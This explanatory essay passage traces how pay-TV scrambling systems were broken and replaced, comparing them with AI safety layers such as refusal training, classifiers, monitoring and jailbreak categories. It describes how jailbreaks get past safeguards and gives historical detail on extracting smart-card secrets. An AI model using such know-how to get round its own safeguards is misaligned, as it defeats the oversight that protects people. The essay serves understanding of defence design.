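# Why pay-TV scrambling kept failing, and what that says about safety layers on AI models

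## How pay-TV scrambling and AI safety layers work

Pay television is television that viewers pay for directly, by subscription or by the programme. The satellite or cable signal also reaches homes that have not paid, so operators scramble it so that only an authorised receiver can show it properly. From the 1980s on, pirates broke these scrambling schemes and operators replaced them, in some cases several times on the same channel.

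Companies that build large AI models have recently taken on the related job of stopping their models from giving harmful help. The models can write software, explain chemistry and find security flaws, and some of that help would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A safety layer is any part a company adds to a model to prevent such help, whether trained into the model or placed around it as separate software. Some users try to get past these layers, and some succeed.

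For both pay-TV scrambling and AI safety layers, it matters whether the protection still works once everyone knows its design. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher can stay secure after its design is public, as long as the key stays secret. How far this applies to a decoder in a stranger's living room, or to a model that takes requests from strangers, depends on what is secret and who holds it.

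### One signal, many homes

Billing was the most obvious reason for operators to control reception, but there were others. Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his 2020 textbook *Security Engineering*, gives the example of a station that has bought the rights to show a film in Poland but whose satellite also covers Germany and Russia. Pornography channels had to prevent reception in countries with strict censorship, such as Ireland. Most operators also wanted to charge extra for events like boxing matches.

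A telephone company can easily disconnect a customer at the exchange, but a satellite broadcaster's signal reaches every home in the area. The check that separates paying homes from non-paying ones therefore has to run on equipment inside the home, which the viewer can open and measure at leisure. The link is also mostly one-way, so the broadcaster can send commands to a decoder but usually can't confirm that the decoder carried them out.

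The ITU's *Conditional-access broadcasting systems* (1992), a recommendation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, measures security by how hard it is for an unauthorised user to gain access to the service. An intruder can unscramble the signal without a key, and how hard that is depends on the scrambling method. An intruder can also obtain the key improperly, which is harder or easier depending on the algorithms and how the operator distributes keys. Once pay-TV systems had keys, commercial pirates mostly targeted the keys.

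### Inside a conditional access system

A conditional access system is the set of keys, messages, cards and boxes that controls which viewers can unscramble a channel. A working group of the European Broadcasting Union, an association of broadcasters, explained how one works in *Functional model of a conditional access system* (1995), which builds up a hypothetical system one part at a time.

A system with only a scrambler at the station and a descrambler in the home stops people with ordinary televisions from watching. But the operator has no way to cut anyone off, so whoever owns a descrambler can watch forever, whether or not they keep paying.

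The descrambler needs a changing input that the operator controls. This is the control word, a key that unscrambles a few seconds of a channel. In 1995, according to the EBU, a control word was typically 60 bits long and changed every two to ten seconds. Sixty bits allow 2^60 values, a little over a billion billion, and someone guessing would have to try half of them on average to find a key that lasts only seconds.

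The station now has to get each control word to the paying homes over a signal that everyone can receive. It encrypts the control word under a longer-lived key, the service key, and broadcasts the result next to the picture in an entitlement control message. With CW for the control word, SK for the service key, E for encryption and D for decryption:

message = E(SK, CW) at the station, and CW = D(SK, message) in the home.

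A neighbour without the service key receives the same message and can do nothing with it. Some systems used a different construction, in which the subscriber's equipment computes the control word from the messages with a keyed hash. This is a function that mixes a secret K into its input and gives an output that nobody without K can predict. Anderson writes it as

CW = MAC(K; ECM1, ECM2, ECM3, ECM4),

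where MAC stands for message authentication code and the ECMs are successive entitlement control messages. Either way, every authorised home watching a channel has to arrive at the same control word, because there is only one scrambled picture.

The operator must also get the service key to subscribers and take it away from people who stop paying. It does this with entitlement management messages, which switch a single decoder or a group of decoders on or off, or deliver a new service key. The operator encrypts these messages too, using secrets that the subscriber's equipment has held from the start. An ordinary business system behind the messages sends out bills and keeps a database of who has subscribed to what.

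Operators could send only about ten messages a second, according to Anderson, so addressing five million subscribers one by one would take most of a week. They therefore relied mainly on orders to stop, and a subscriber's equipment kept working until one arrived.

Most major European systems kept the subscriber's secrets on a smart card, a removable card with a chip in it. The box picked the entitlement messages out of the incoming signal and passed them to the card. The card checked whether the subscriber was allowed to watch the channel and, if so, worked out the control word and returned it. The box used it to unscramble the picture and sound until the next control word was due.

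Operators split the work between box and card largely because of money. Scrambling video took an expensive custom chip, which had to stay in use for years to pay for itself, while the card was cheap and the operator could post a new one. In a card swap, the operator replaces every subscriber's card with a new generation after pirates have broken the old one. Anderson says this cost several dollars a subscriber, which was painful but possible; replacing every box would have cost much more. An operator can also try a countermeasure, a signal or change that disables pirate cards but leaves legitimate ones working.

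The EBU group assumed that operators would need such remedies. It held that no conditional access technology can be perfectly secure, and aimed instead to make piracy difficult or unprofitable enough, with help from the law, that few people bother. Neither remedy easily stops card sharing, in which someone passes the control words from one paid card to many unpaid receivers, because the card is genuine and each control word is a tiny amount of data that works in every receiver.

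### Analogue, hybrid and digital systems

Not every pay-TV system had all these parts. *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, a set of slides by the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn, sorts the systems into analogue, hybrid and digital generations.

Analogue systems, available from the 1970s, spoiled the picture by altering the signal. They removed the timing pulses that mark the start of each line, or disrupted the television circuit that sets the signal's strength. Decoding did not depend on cryptography, so there was often no key to steal. Anyone who could work out what the station had done to the signal could build a circuit to undo it. Anderson remarks that this took an oscilloscope and persistence.

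Hybrid systems appeared in the late 1980s. The broadcast was still an analogue television signal, but cryptography and smart cards controlled who could unscramble it. In a typical hybrid system, the station cut each line of the picture at a point derived from the control word and swapped the two halves. The viewer's box stored one line at a time in digital memory and swapped the halves back. Sky's VideoCrypt in Britain worked this way. The scrambling was weak because a line with its halves swapped still contains all of its original content, and neighbouring lines of a television picture look much alike. Kuhn concluded that analogue and hybrid systems do not keep the signal confidential at all, however well the cards manage the keys.

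In a digital system the picture is a stream of bits, and a cipher can encrypt the whole stream. The American satellite service DirecTV was already digital in the 1990s, and according to Anderson, the major operators in developed countries switched in the early 2000s. Digital encryption made it far harder to recover the picture without a key. It did much less to prevent key theft, because subscribers still had a card at home that produced control words on request.

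### Kerckhoffs's principle, and what can become public

The standard advice on ciphers comes from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like.

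Kerckhoffs's principle in its modern form is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, also gives a shorter version by the American mathematician Claude Shannon, "the enemy knows the system". Under the principle, designers plan as though the design were already public, but they don't have to publish it.

Kerckhoffs thought an army should learn to do without secrecy in the material part of its system, meaning the tables, code dictionaries or machines that people need in order to use it. He reasoned that an army has to hand these out widely, and that any engagement may put a copy in enemy hands even if nobody turns traitor. Petitcolas generalizes that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change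 keys essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on in the middle of a long campaign.

He assumed that the officers who hold the key want to keep the message from the enemy. That assumption fails in pay-TV, because a subscriber has no particular wish to keep the film from the neighbours, and a pirate can take out a subscription. The operator has to deliver a working key, sealed in a chip, to people who may be its adversaries.

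Three different things can become public in such a system, and much of the argument over pay-TV piracy turns on which of them did.

A system's design specifies which messages exist, what each part does with them, and often which algorithms the parts use. Some operators used designs that anyone could look up. Kuhn (1999), in *TV-Crypt Terminology and Introductory Literature*, notes that EuroCrypt, a hybrid system, was a published European standard and that a patent application described VideoCrypt. Publishing the design does not weaken a system that meets Kerckhoffs's requirement.

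The code inside a device is the program that runs in the card or the box. It can contain much that the published design leaves out, such as a secret hash function or routines written to be hard to follow. Engineers with laboratory equipment can extract it. Kuhn judged that disguised code and customised processors delayed pirates by only a few days, and he recommended more flexible key management instead, citing Kerckhoffs.

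The key is the secret value that the code uses, such as SK or K in the formulas above. The damage from an exposed key depends on how many cards hold it. The operator can shut off a single card if its own key is exposed, but when every card holds the same master key, one compromised card exposes the whole system, which is why Kuhn thought the smart cards of the time were unsuitable for holding global secrets.

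Code and key are not always easy to tell apart, because an algorithm serves as a key when a system's security depends on keeping it secret. It makes a poor key, though, since an operator can send out a new key in a message, while a new algorithm may require new cards. It is therefore hard to judge how serious a leak of a system's "code" is without knowing what the code contained and what the system relied on to stay secure.

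### The layers on an AI model

A large AI model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that offers the model as a service adds several other things.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the company or a business customer places before the user's message. It can set the model's role and the subjects it should avoid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its system prompts. In a 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards, it said it does not try to prevent techniques for extracting them.

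Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It adjusts the model's weights to make refusal more likely, and does not give the model a list of forbidden topics to look up. The resulting tendency to refuse can be stronger or weaker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports one set of tests made up of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. The company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

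A safety classifier is a separate model or internal detector that checks requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that run during the conversation, looking for potentially dangerous tasks in the user's requests and harmful material in the model's output. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers have published the designs of some safety classifiers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

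Every classifier of this kind faces a trade-off. Suppose it gives each request x a score s(x) for how dangerous the request looks, and blocks requests that score at or above a threshold t. Lowering t catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. No value of t can catch every harmful request and allow every harmless one unless the scores separate the two perfectly. In cybersecurity they can't, because a defender and an attacker may ask for exactly the same thing.

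Anthropic has published the four categories it uses to decide which cybersecurity requests Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, even though security professionals do that work every day. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. The classifiers deliberately block a large fraction of the fourth category, low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find. Anthropic calls this overblocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, many queries flagged on that later model go to a less capable model instead of going unanswered.

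Account monitoring is slower than the other layers but covers more activity. A classifier that checks one conversation may miss a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, so providers also analyse patterns of use after the fact. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the analyst firm Forrester, reports that the stated purpose is to catch new kinds of attack and abuse spread over several requests. Providers can also use what they learn about an account in the other layers. OpenAI, for example, has its model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk.

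Providers can also loosen the layers for particular customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. A company can therefore add or remove much of the protection without building a different model.

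### Who holds the parts, and what a jailbreak is

All of this describes a hosted model, which users reach over the internet and which runs only on the provider's computers or on cloud machines under the provider's terms. Users send and receive text, but they can't access the weights, classifiers or monitoring records. The provider can change any of these overnight without sending users anything.

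Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, then run and alter them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can weaken that training by training the model further. The download does not include a classifier that the developer runs on its own servers. The developer can release a classifier as a companion program, but whoever runs the model can choose whether to use it. The developer also cannot monitor conversations on someone else's machine.

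A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safety layers. It needs no access to the weights, so hosted models are vulnerable too. Jailbreaks vary widely in what they yield. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it only gets through requests in the safety margin, which are blocked even though they are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak yields only a specific piece of dangerous help. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker does not need to find a new one for each task.

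Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof. It relies on "defence in depth", a combination of layers none of which is adequate alone. It aims to make successful jailbreaks hard to produce and to find the serious ones before attackers do.

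## The first analogue systems: Canal+ in France and VideoCipher II in North America

France's first pay-TV channel, Canal+, began broadcasting on 4 November 1984. It sent recent films and sport from ordinary transmitters to ordinary rooftop aerials, got most of its income from subscriptions, and rented each subscriber a decoder. Its scrambling system, Discret 11, had no smart card, and subscribers received their codes by post.

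### How Discret 11 worked

A television draws its picture in horizontal lines, each from left to right. Discret 11 delayed each line by 0, 902 or 1,804 nanoseconds. According to *Discret 11, the French TV encryption of the 80's* (Sanglard, 2020), this shifted the line to the right by 0, 13 or 26 points out of about 700, which was enough to spoil the picture and needed only cheap analogue parts. A simple pseudo-random number generator, seeded with an 11-bit key, chose the delay for each line and restarted every six frames. A decoder with the same key generated the same numbers and realigned the lines. The system scrambled the sound without a key, by swapping its high and low frequencies around a fixed point.

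An 11-bit key has 2^11 = 2,048 possible values. A Belgian appeal court put the number of possible monthly codes at 2,046 (*Canal + c. J.M. Defraine*, Dossiers Brevets, 1991). Each key lasted a month, whereas control words in later systems lasted seconds. Someone trying one code a second could test them all in about 34 minutes, and the correct code would then work for the rest of the month.

Canal+'s engineers anticipated that people would try to guess the code. Each subscriber received an eight-digit code by post, which the decoder combined with its own serial number to work out the key. A subscriber therefore couldn't lend the code to a friend, and a non-subscriber couldn't get in by trying a couple of thousand short numbers on the keypad. But anyone who built a different decoder could skip the code and the serial number and work with the 11-bit key directly.

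### The decoder plans

The hobby magazine *Radio Plans* set out to publish plans for a pirate decoder in its December 1984 issue. Canal+ went to court at once, and on 22 November 1984, eighteen days after the channel's launch, the president of the main civil court in Paris ordered a halt to the issue's distribution. The Paris appeal court upheld the order a week later, and France's highest civil court did so on 27 May 1987 (Gouteyron, 1987, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a report to the French Senate).

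The drawings leaked anyway. Sanglard writes that the court stopped the magazine before it printed them, but an order against distribution suggests that copies already existed, which might explain the leak. People photocopied the drawings widely, and *Le Quotidien de Paris* then printed them, supposedly for viewers in Belgium, Luxembourg and Monaco. Electronics shops were soon offering the complete list of parts to customers who asked for one particular delay chip.

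Canal+ had won an order against one magazine, but French criminal law gave it little to use against decoder makers. The courts did not treat a television programme as something that could be stolen. Software copyright didn't help either because, as Gouteyron explains, the pirate decoders were original devices running different software from Canal+'s. The bill before the Senate proposed up to two years in prison for making or selling pirate decoders, and a fine of up to 15,000 francs for knowingly buying one. It also covered people who passed the channel on to others. In the month of the launch, for example, a subscriber in Grenoble had supplied an entire apartment building by recording the programmes and feeding them into the shared aerial with a slight delay.

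In Belgium, where Canal+ accepted no subscribers, pirate decoders became an ordinary retail product, and a manufacturer near Liège sold them in quantity to shops. The device could also unscramble Scandinavian channels for anyone with a satellite dish, but a court found that people mainly bought it for Canal+. Its manual explained how to search for the new code each month and gave the number of possibilities. In June 1987 a commercial court refused to stop the sales, partly because it thought a foreign channel that supplied no decoders in Belgium could not be harmed there. On 20 April 1990 the Liège appeal court banned the sales and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each breach. The judge reasoned that Canal+ paid for films according to a known number of potential viewers, and that uncontrolled sales of decoders would raise the price or delay the films.

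Canal+ kept Discret 11 for years after the plans came out. It began moving to a new system, Nagravision, in 1992 and had retired the old one by 1995. Guillou and Giachetti, writing for television engineers in the 1990s, counted about 3.5 million French subscribers on Canal+'s Discret system, so the channel had built a large business despite widespread piracy.

The leaked plans spared pirates the work of figuring out the circuit. They probably made mass piracy start sooner, but secrecy is unlikely to have prevented it, since every subscriber had a working copy of the circuit at home. Canal+ could change its key, as Kerckhoffs required, and did so every month, but there were only 2,046 possible keys, so a pirate could find the new one with a short search.

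### VideoCipher II's sound and picture

In the United States, people were watching satellite channels at home before the channels were scrambled. The film channel HBO began sending its programmes to cable companies by satellite in 1975, and a year later people with home dishes were picking them up. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Satellite Home Viewers Act of 1988* (1988) estimates that the number of home dishes grew from 5,000 in 1980 to more than two million in 1988. Over roughly the same period, the price of a complete system fell from as much as $36,000 to $1,000 or less. A 1984 law let dish owners watch unscrambled cable channels for free if the channels had not set up a system for selling to them.

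HBO started scrambling on 15 January 1986. Many dish owners resented being asked to pay for a channel they had been receiving for free. Paleotronic's *The Adventures of Captain Midnight* describes a Florida dish dealer who lost most of his business overnight and took a part-time job at a satellite transmitting station. That April, he used the station's equipment to jam an HBO film for four and a half minutes.

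HBO and the other channels had settled on VideoCipher II, which M/A-COM Linkabit developed and General Instrument later took over. *The VideoCipher II Satellite Television Scrambling System* (Medress, 1987), a General Instrument paper, reports that by 1987 more than 50 programming services had chosen the system and hundreds of thousands of descramblers were in operation.

VideoCipher II protected the sound far better than the picture. It digitized the sound and encrypted it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher whose design the US government had published for general use. Jerrold Heller of M/A-COM Linkabit told the cable industry that VideoCipher used DES "for the highest level of security protection". DES has 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

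VideoCipher II kept the picture as an analogue signal but inverted it and moved or removed parts that a television needs to display it properly. *Re: Tech: Encryption and Satellites* (1994), a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, said that people could allegedly rebuild the missing timing signal and get a watchable picture. To get the sound, they would have to break DES or find a weakness elsewhere in the system. Few people wanted to watch films in silence, so the encrypted sound was the channels' main protection.

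### Attacking the box

Pirates broke VideoCipher II by tampering with the descrambler. *U.S. v. Davis* (1992), a federal appeal ruling from the Eighth Circuit, describes how the system was meant to work. Every descrambler had its own address, comparable to a telephone number. When a customer paid for a channel, the satellite sent a message to that address, and a chip in the descrambler then allowed the channel through. General Instrument covered the chip with epoxy resin to deter tampering, but pirates replaced the chip with one that had altered instructions.

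Some of these chips gave the unit a paying customer's address. Authorisation signals sent by satellite then worked on every copy as well as the original, and since the descramblers sent nothing back, the operator couldn't tell that several units shared an address. Other chips opened every channel once the unit was authorised for one. Pirates named this method after the Three Musketeers, whose motto was "all for one and one for all". In both cases, the pirates changed the authorisation check and left the DES decryption of the sound as it was.

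One dish dealer testified to Congress that competitors who sold altered units made an average of $1,000 or more on each, and could afford to sell the rest of their equipment at cost. The dealer said that an honest dealer could not compete with them.

### Counting the altered boxes

Estimates of the scale of piracy came mostly from the satellite industry. In 1988 its trade association, the Satellite Broadcasting and Communications Association, estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 descramblers were pirated and about 400,000 had not been tampered with, which would mean that close to half were illegal.

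The association also told Congress that about 500,000 dish households subscribed to satellite-delivered networks or independent stations, which is more than the number of untampered boxes. Some subscribers would have owned altered boxes, because an owner with a Musketeers chip had to pay for one channel to get the rest. The two figures may also have come from different months. The Los Angeles Times' *Scrambling Over Satellite Dishes Renewed* reported in 1989 that about 500,000 homes had descramblers and that 15,000 more were getting them each month. That total is so close to the association's count of subscribers that the newspaper was probably leaving out most of the pirate boxes.

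By January 1992 General Instrument estimated that 600,000 people in the United States were stealing signals with altered descramblers, plus an unknown number abroad. The company had a commercial interest in a high number, because it hoped to sell each of these people a new box. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Scrambled Signals* cites an unattributed estimate that only 10% of three million dish owners, or 300,000 households, were paying after six years of scrambling. The other 2.7 million were not necessarily pirates, since a dish owner could watch whatever was still unscrambled without a descrambler. Together, the two estimates imply about two pirates for every paying customer. If the association's subscriber count was also right, the number of people paying had fallen by about 40% since 1988, though the sources may have counted different things.

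### Replacing the boxes

Congress responded first with heavier penalties. The 1988 bill set a maximum of five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for each illegal device made or sold, and *The Home Dish Market* records that it became law. The FBI and the film industry's trade association investigated sellers together, and in one case sent an undercover agent to have four units altered, according to *U.S. v. Harrell*. In another case, Judge Browning noted that a man who had modified VideoCipher II units received a 35-month sentence. The channels also went from changing their keys monthly to changing them almost daily. Pirate suppliers responded with add-on modems that fetched the new keys by telephone.

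In 1988, General Instrument announced that it would release new hardware, VideoCipher II Plus, in June 1989, but the Museum of Broadcast Communications dates the release to late 1991. The new unit used one chip instead of several, and it was supposed to stop working if anyone tried to copy or replace that chip. Another version, VideoCipher RS (for "renewable security"), added a card slot so that the company could respond to any later break by replacing the card.

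To get to that point, General Instrument had to replace the boxes once. In January 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *New Signal Descrambler Aims to Foil Satellite-Dish ‘Pirates’* reported that the company would give about 250,000 new descramblers to legitimate subscribers, at a cost of more than $50 million. The channels would then change the signal that autumn and black out everyone else. The replacement cost about $200 a subscriber, compared with the several dollars that *Copyright and DRM* gives for a later card swap. General Instrument expected to earn the money back from the pirates, who would have to buy a new unit for $399 to $500 and then subscribe. If all 600,000 pirates had bought one at the lower price, they would have spent about $240 million.

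The changeover ran late, and in April 1994 the Cypherpunks exchange still described HBO, Showtime and several other pay channels as in the second stage of the move. But once a channel had left the old signal, an altered VideoCipher II box was nearly useless for watching it. The box could often still show the picture, because the new system scrambled the picture in the same way, but it had no sound.

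General Instrument achieved this without changing the cipher. *Re: Tech: Encryption and Satellites* notes that VideoCipher II, the Plus version and the cards then in use for the renewable system all relied on DES. If a weakness in DES had been responsible for the piracy, new boxes running the same cipher would not have stopped it. DirecTV's digital service soon gave pirates a more attractive target, which may also explain some of the later drop in piracy.

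Decoder makers in France could write their own software from scratch, because they needed only a description of Discret 11 and a short search for the key. American pirates had to start with a genuine VideoCipher box and most of its program. When HBO and Showtime sued a company that had financed and distributed pirate decoding software, the court found that the software incorporated 86% of their protected code, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Cable/Home Commc'n Corp. v. Network Prods., Inc.*

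## Sky's VideoCrypt cards in Europe, 1989 to 2001

General Instrument had to give away complete descramblers to recover from the VideoCipher II break. Sky, the British satellite broadcaster later known as BSkyB, chose a system that looked cheaper to repair. VideoCrypt, introduced in 1989, kept its secrets on a smart card that Sky could replace by post. In *Pay TV FAQ*, McCormac (1995) calls this the "Secure Detachable Microcontroller". McCormac edited *Hack Watch News*, an Irish newsletter on television piracy, and is the main source for the pirates' side of the story.

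### How VideoCrypt worked

VideoCrypt cut each line of the picture at one of 256 possible points and swapped the two pieces. *Some technical details about Videocrypt* (Kuhn, 1996) gives an example in which a line whose points run 0123456789 is broadcast as 4567890123. VideoCrypt left the sound unscrambled, whereas sound had been the best-protected part of VideoCipher II.

Several times a second, the station broadcast a 32-byte message in the invisible lines at the top of the picture. About every 2.5 seconds, the card hashed one of these messages with a secret function to produce a 60-bit control word, which it passed to the box. The box used the control word to start a pseudo-random number generator, which produced the cut points for the next 2.5 seconds. The messages also carried commands to switch individual cards on or off, and a short digital signature so that cards would accept only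 messages from the station.

Much of this was public. Cohen and Hashkes's patent, *System for controlling access to broadcast transmissions*, describes the messages, the signature and the card's job. The patent presents it as a feature that the boxes "contain no cryptographic secrets" and that all cards compute the same control word. It also says that a card's machine code is attached as an annex, though Sky's later cards may not have run that code. The main text does not specify the hash function, so pirates who had read it still needed that function and its keys, both of which were in every subscriber's card.

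The patent also gave the box a way to recognise a genuine card, using a test named after the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. Each card has a public number V and a secret S, chosen so that S² = V mod N. Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N, which is the product of two large primes that only the card issuer knows. The test has four steps:

1. The card picks a random number R and sends X = R² mod N.
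2. The box sends a bit Q, either 0 or 1.
3. The card answers Y = R if Q is 0, or Y = R·S mod N if Q is 1.
4. The box checks that Y² equals X mod N in the first case, or X·V mod N in the second.

An impostor without S can prepare for either value of Q but not both, so repeated tests should expose it, and the box needs no secret to run them.

The published VideoCrypt design included a test to detect clone cards, but according to Kuhn's slides on pay-TV attacks, the first generation of boxes did not reject cards that failed it. A box that did enforce the test kept no record of earlier exchanges, so a clone could repeat answers that a genuine card had once given. Sky could not easily correct the boxes because, as McCormac writes in *Has DSS Been Hacked?*, there were too many to upgrade and many had long since disappeared into mainland Europe.

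### The 07 card

Some early attacks stopped the operator from switching a card off, without extracting the card's secrets. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes pay-TV cards that started with every channel enabled and relied on broadcast orders to disable the ones a subscriber had not paid for. The card needed a higher voltage from the box to record such an order. Subscribers who blocked that voltage could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. In 1992, according to McCormac, pirates modified a chip in the VideoCrypt box to filter out orders addressed to the card.

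A far more serious break came in early 1993, when someone obtained the secret hash functions of Sky and several other VideoCrypt stations. Most of these stations used the same algorithm and differed only in a 32-byte table of keys. Kuhn did not know whether someone at the card manufacturer, News Datacom, had leaked the information or someone had read it out of a card's chip. Operators could also leak secrets themselves. *Copyright and DRM* describes how someone bought a second-hand PC and recovered a pay-TV operator's deleted subscriber management system from it, including the master keys.

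Pirates could now make clone cards from a cheap microcontroller on a small circuit board. The clones returned the right control words but lacked the routines for switching channels off, so Sky's ordinary orders had no effect on them. Sky responded by sending unusual messages that genuine cards and clones handled differently. These disabled the clones several times in 1993, but Kuhn says pirates found and corrected the bugs quite easily each time.

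The pirates' own cards were not secure either. Others routinely extracted the programs from them, which helped the break spread across Europe. In March 1994 Kuhn and others produced Season7, a program that let a PC stand in for the smart card. They named it after the seventh and final season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which Sky was showing but viewers in Germany could not subscribe to see. A former user writing for Hackaday remembers the program as cumbersome and unreliable, because Sky kept changing the algorithm.

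McCormac claims that 500,000 pirate cards forced Sky to issue its next card ten months early. Sky estimated in a court affidavit that it had lost 50,000 subscribers to piracy between January and mid-May 1994. Both figures could be roughly right, since many pirate viewers lived where Sky sold no subscriptions and others would never have paid. The ten-month figure is harder to confirm. Kuhn noticed that the month number in Sky's messages jumped from May to August on the day of the switch, which suggests that Sky had at some point planned the switch for August.

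### The 09 card

Sky skipped the 08 card because it was almost identical to the broken 07. In February 1994 it began sending out the 09 card, which had a new architecture and algorithm. When Sky switched to the 09 on 18 May, the Sky clones and Season7 stopped working. The swap reportedly cost about £21 million, or around £10 for each of Sky's roughly two million subscribers.

A month later, pirates bought part of the 09 card's code at an auction in London. This let them watch for a few weeks before Sky changed its codes.

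Sky could also reprogram the 09 card by satellite, using commands disguised as extra card numbers in the ordinary messages. These "nanocommands", as hackers called them, made countermeasures much more powerful. *Copyright and DRM* explains that an operator could feed into the hash any calculation that gave a different result on a clone, even if only because of timing, so that the clone returned a useless control word. Some of Sky's commands jumped into obscure parts of the card's machine code that were hard to reproduce on another chip.

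This feature was secure only as long as pirates didn't know the algorithm and the message format. By the end of July 1994, hackers had learned enough to write Phoenix, a program that could switch cards back on after Sky switched them off. McCormac says Sky initially took a few days to disable these cards again, and later only hours. Pirates responded by combining Phoenix with a filter that blocked the switch-off commands.

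Sky could repair its cards remotely by sending them nanocommands. When it used these commands against Phoenix, the hackers studied what each one did. They found one that mixed a byte of the card's protected memory into the hash, and another that stopped the calculation and returned the result. A byte has only 256 possible values, so they could use the two commands to work out the memory one byte at a time. McCormac dates the complete break to four months after the auction, or about October 1994.

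Three new versions of the Season program appeared around Christmas. Sky disabled them and the pirate cards on 4 January 1995, and the programmers released updates. Sky and the programmers continued this way for most of the year, every few weeks in the later months. Many owners had to send their pirate cards back to the dealer for each update. Some of the more expensive cards had a keypad, and the owner phoned an answering machine for the numbers to type in. Others had a modem.

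The constant updates made pirate cards less attractive, but *Copyright and DRM* estimates that Sky was still losing 5% of its revenue to them by mid-1995. Timing also mattered, because disabling a pirate's cards after many people had bought them did more damage to the pirate's reputation, but waiting too long might let the pirate earn enough to become a lasting problem.

### The 10 card and its successors

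On 31 October 1995 Sky switched to the 10 card, which had a custom-made chip alongside its microcontroller. Pirates now had to read out the card's program and also work out what the custom chip did, which in cards of this kind could mean tracing thousands of logic gates. Three weeks later, McCormac knew of one claimed break but no pirate cards, and expected them to cost about £200 when they arrived.

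Two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, reconstructed the algorithm. But according to Kuhn's *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* (2000), it never became public, so hobbyists could not update their free programs. Sky and its supplier, by then called NDS, acted successfully against both pirates. By March 2000 Sky was using a 12 card. Kuhn writes that specialists had broken the 11 and 12 cards too, but chose not to show this publicly. He gives no details, though as the author of Season7 he was well placed to hear about it.

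The secrets on the later cards may therefore have leaked just as those on the 07 did, but with much less damage to Sky. Only a handful of laboratories could still do the work. *Copyright and DRM* reports that the industry drew many of them in with consultancy deals or sponsorship and monitored the rest.

### Shared control words and restored pictures

Replacing the cards made stolen hash functions and keys useless. Kuhn warned in 1996 that no new generation of cards could fix two other weaknesses, which lay outside the card.

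Card sharing was possible because nothing tied a control word to a particular card or box. The owner of a genuine card could record the control words for a programme and publish them, and people who had taped the scrambled broadcast could use them to unscramble it later. An hour of television needed 1,440 control words of 60 bits each, or about 11 kilobytes, which was a small file even in the 1990s.

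This form of card sharing exploited the identical control words that the patent had advertised. It worked whatever algorithm was on the card, so it kept working after the switch to the 10 card. Kuhn's slides call it common practice, but *Copyright and DRM* describes it as a minor nuisance to the industry because few viewers would buy or build the adapter. It was probably common only among hobbyists.

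The other weakness was the similarity between neighbouring lines, which let a computer restore the picture without a card or key. It could try all 256 cut points for each line and keep the one that best matched the line to its neighbour. Kuhn did this in real time in 1995, but he needed a university supercomputer. The picture was visibly worse than the original, and the equipment cost far more than a subscription. By 2000 an ordinary PC could do the same work.

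Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* argues that this attack would have broken the system completely if it had been practical earlier, however well the cards managed their keys. It concludes that hybrid scrambling lasted "(just) long enough".

### Anderson and Kuhn on tamper resistance

Sky's cards were not the only ones to be broken. Anderson and Kuhn reported in 1996 that "smartcards are broken routinely", and argued that the critical question is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. A bank can prevent that by keeping its security equipment in a guarded computer room, but a pay-TV operator has to send its cards to subscribers.

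Their most striking example was a processor from Dallas Semiconductor that a European government agency had described as the most secure on general sale. Some pay-TV systems used it to store secrets. Kuhn broke it in a student laboratory in less than three months, with a PC and about $300 of other equipment. He exploited the way it handled encrypted instructions, without opening the chip or breaking its encryption. The pirates had relied on the same family of chips, which McCormac found in the keypad cards of 1995.

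A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a designer can only make extracting them slower and more expensive. Anderson and Kuhn's evidence is demonstrations and expert opinion, so it doesn't show how often cards fail or how long a good one lasts. But the official's view fits what happened at Sky, where the 10 card made extraction slow and expensive enough to keep its algorithm out of public circulation.

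Anderson and Kuhn advised engineers to ensure that breaking a moderate number of devices would not be disastrous. VideoCrypt failed this standard because all of Sky's cards shared the same secrets. Anderson and Kuhn also wanted hostile testing before release, and observed that pay-TV companies "got their hostile review once their systems were fielded".

### Where pirate cards were legal

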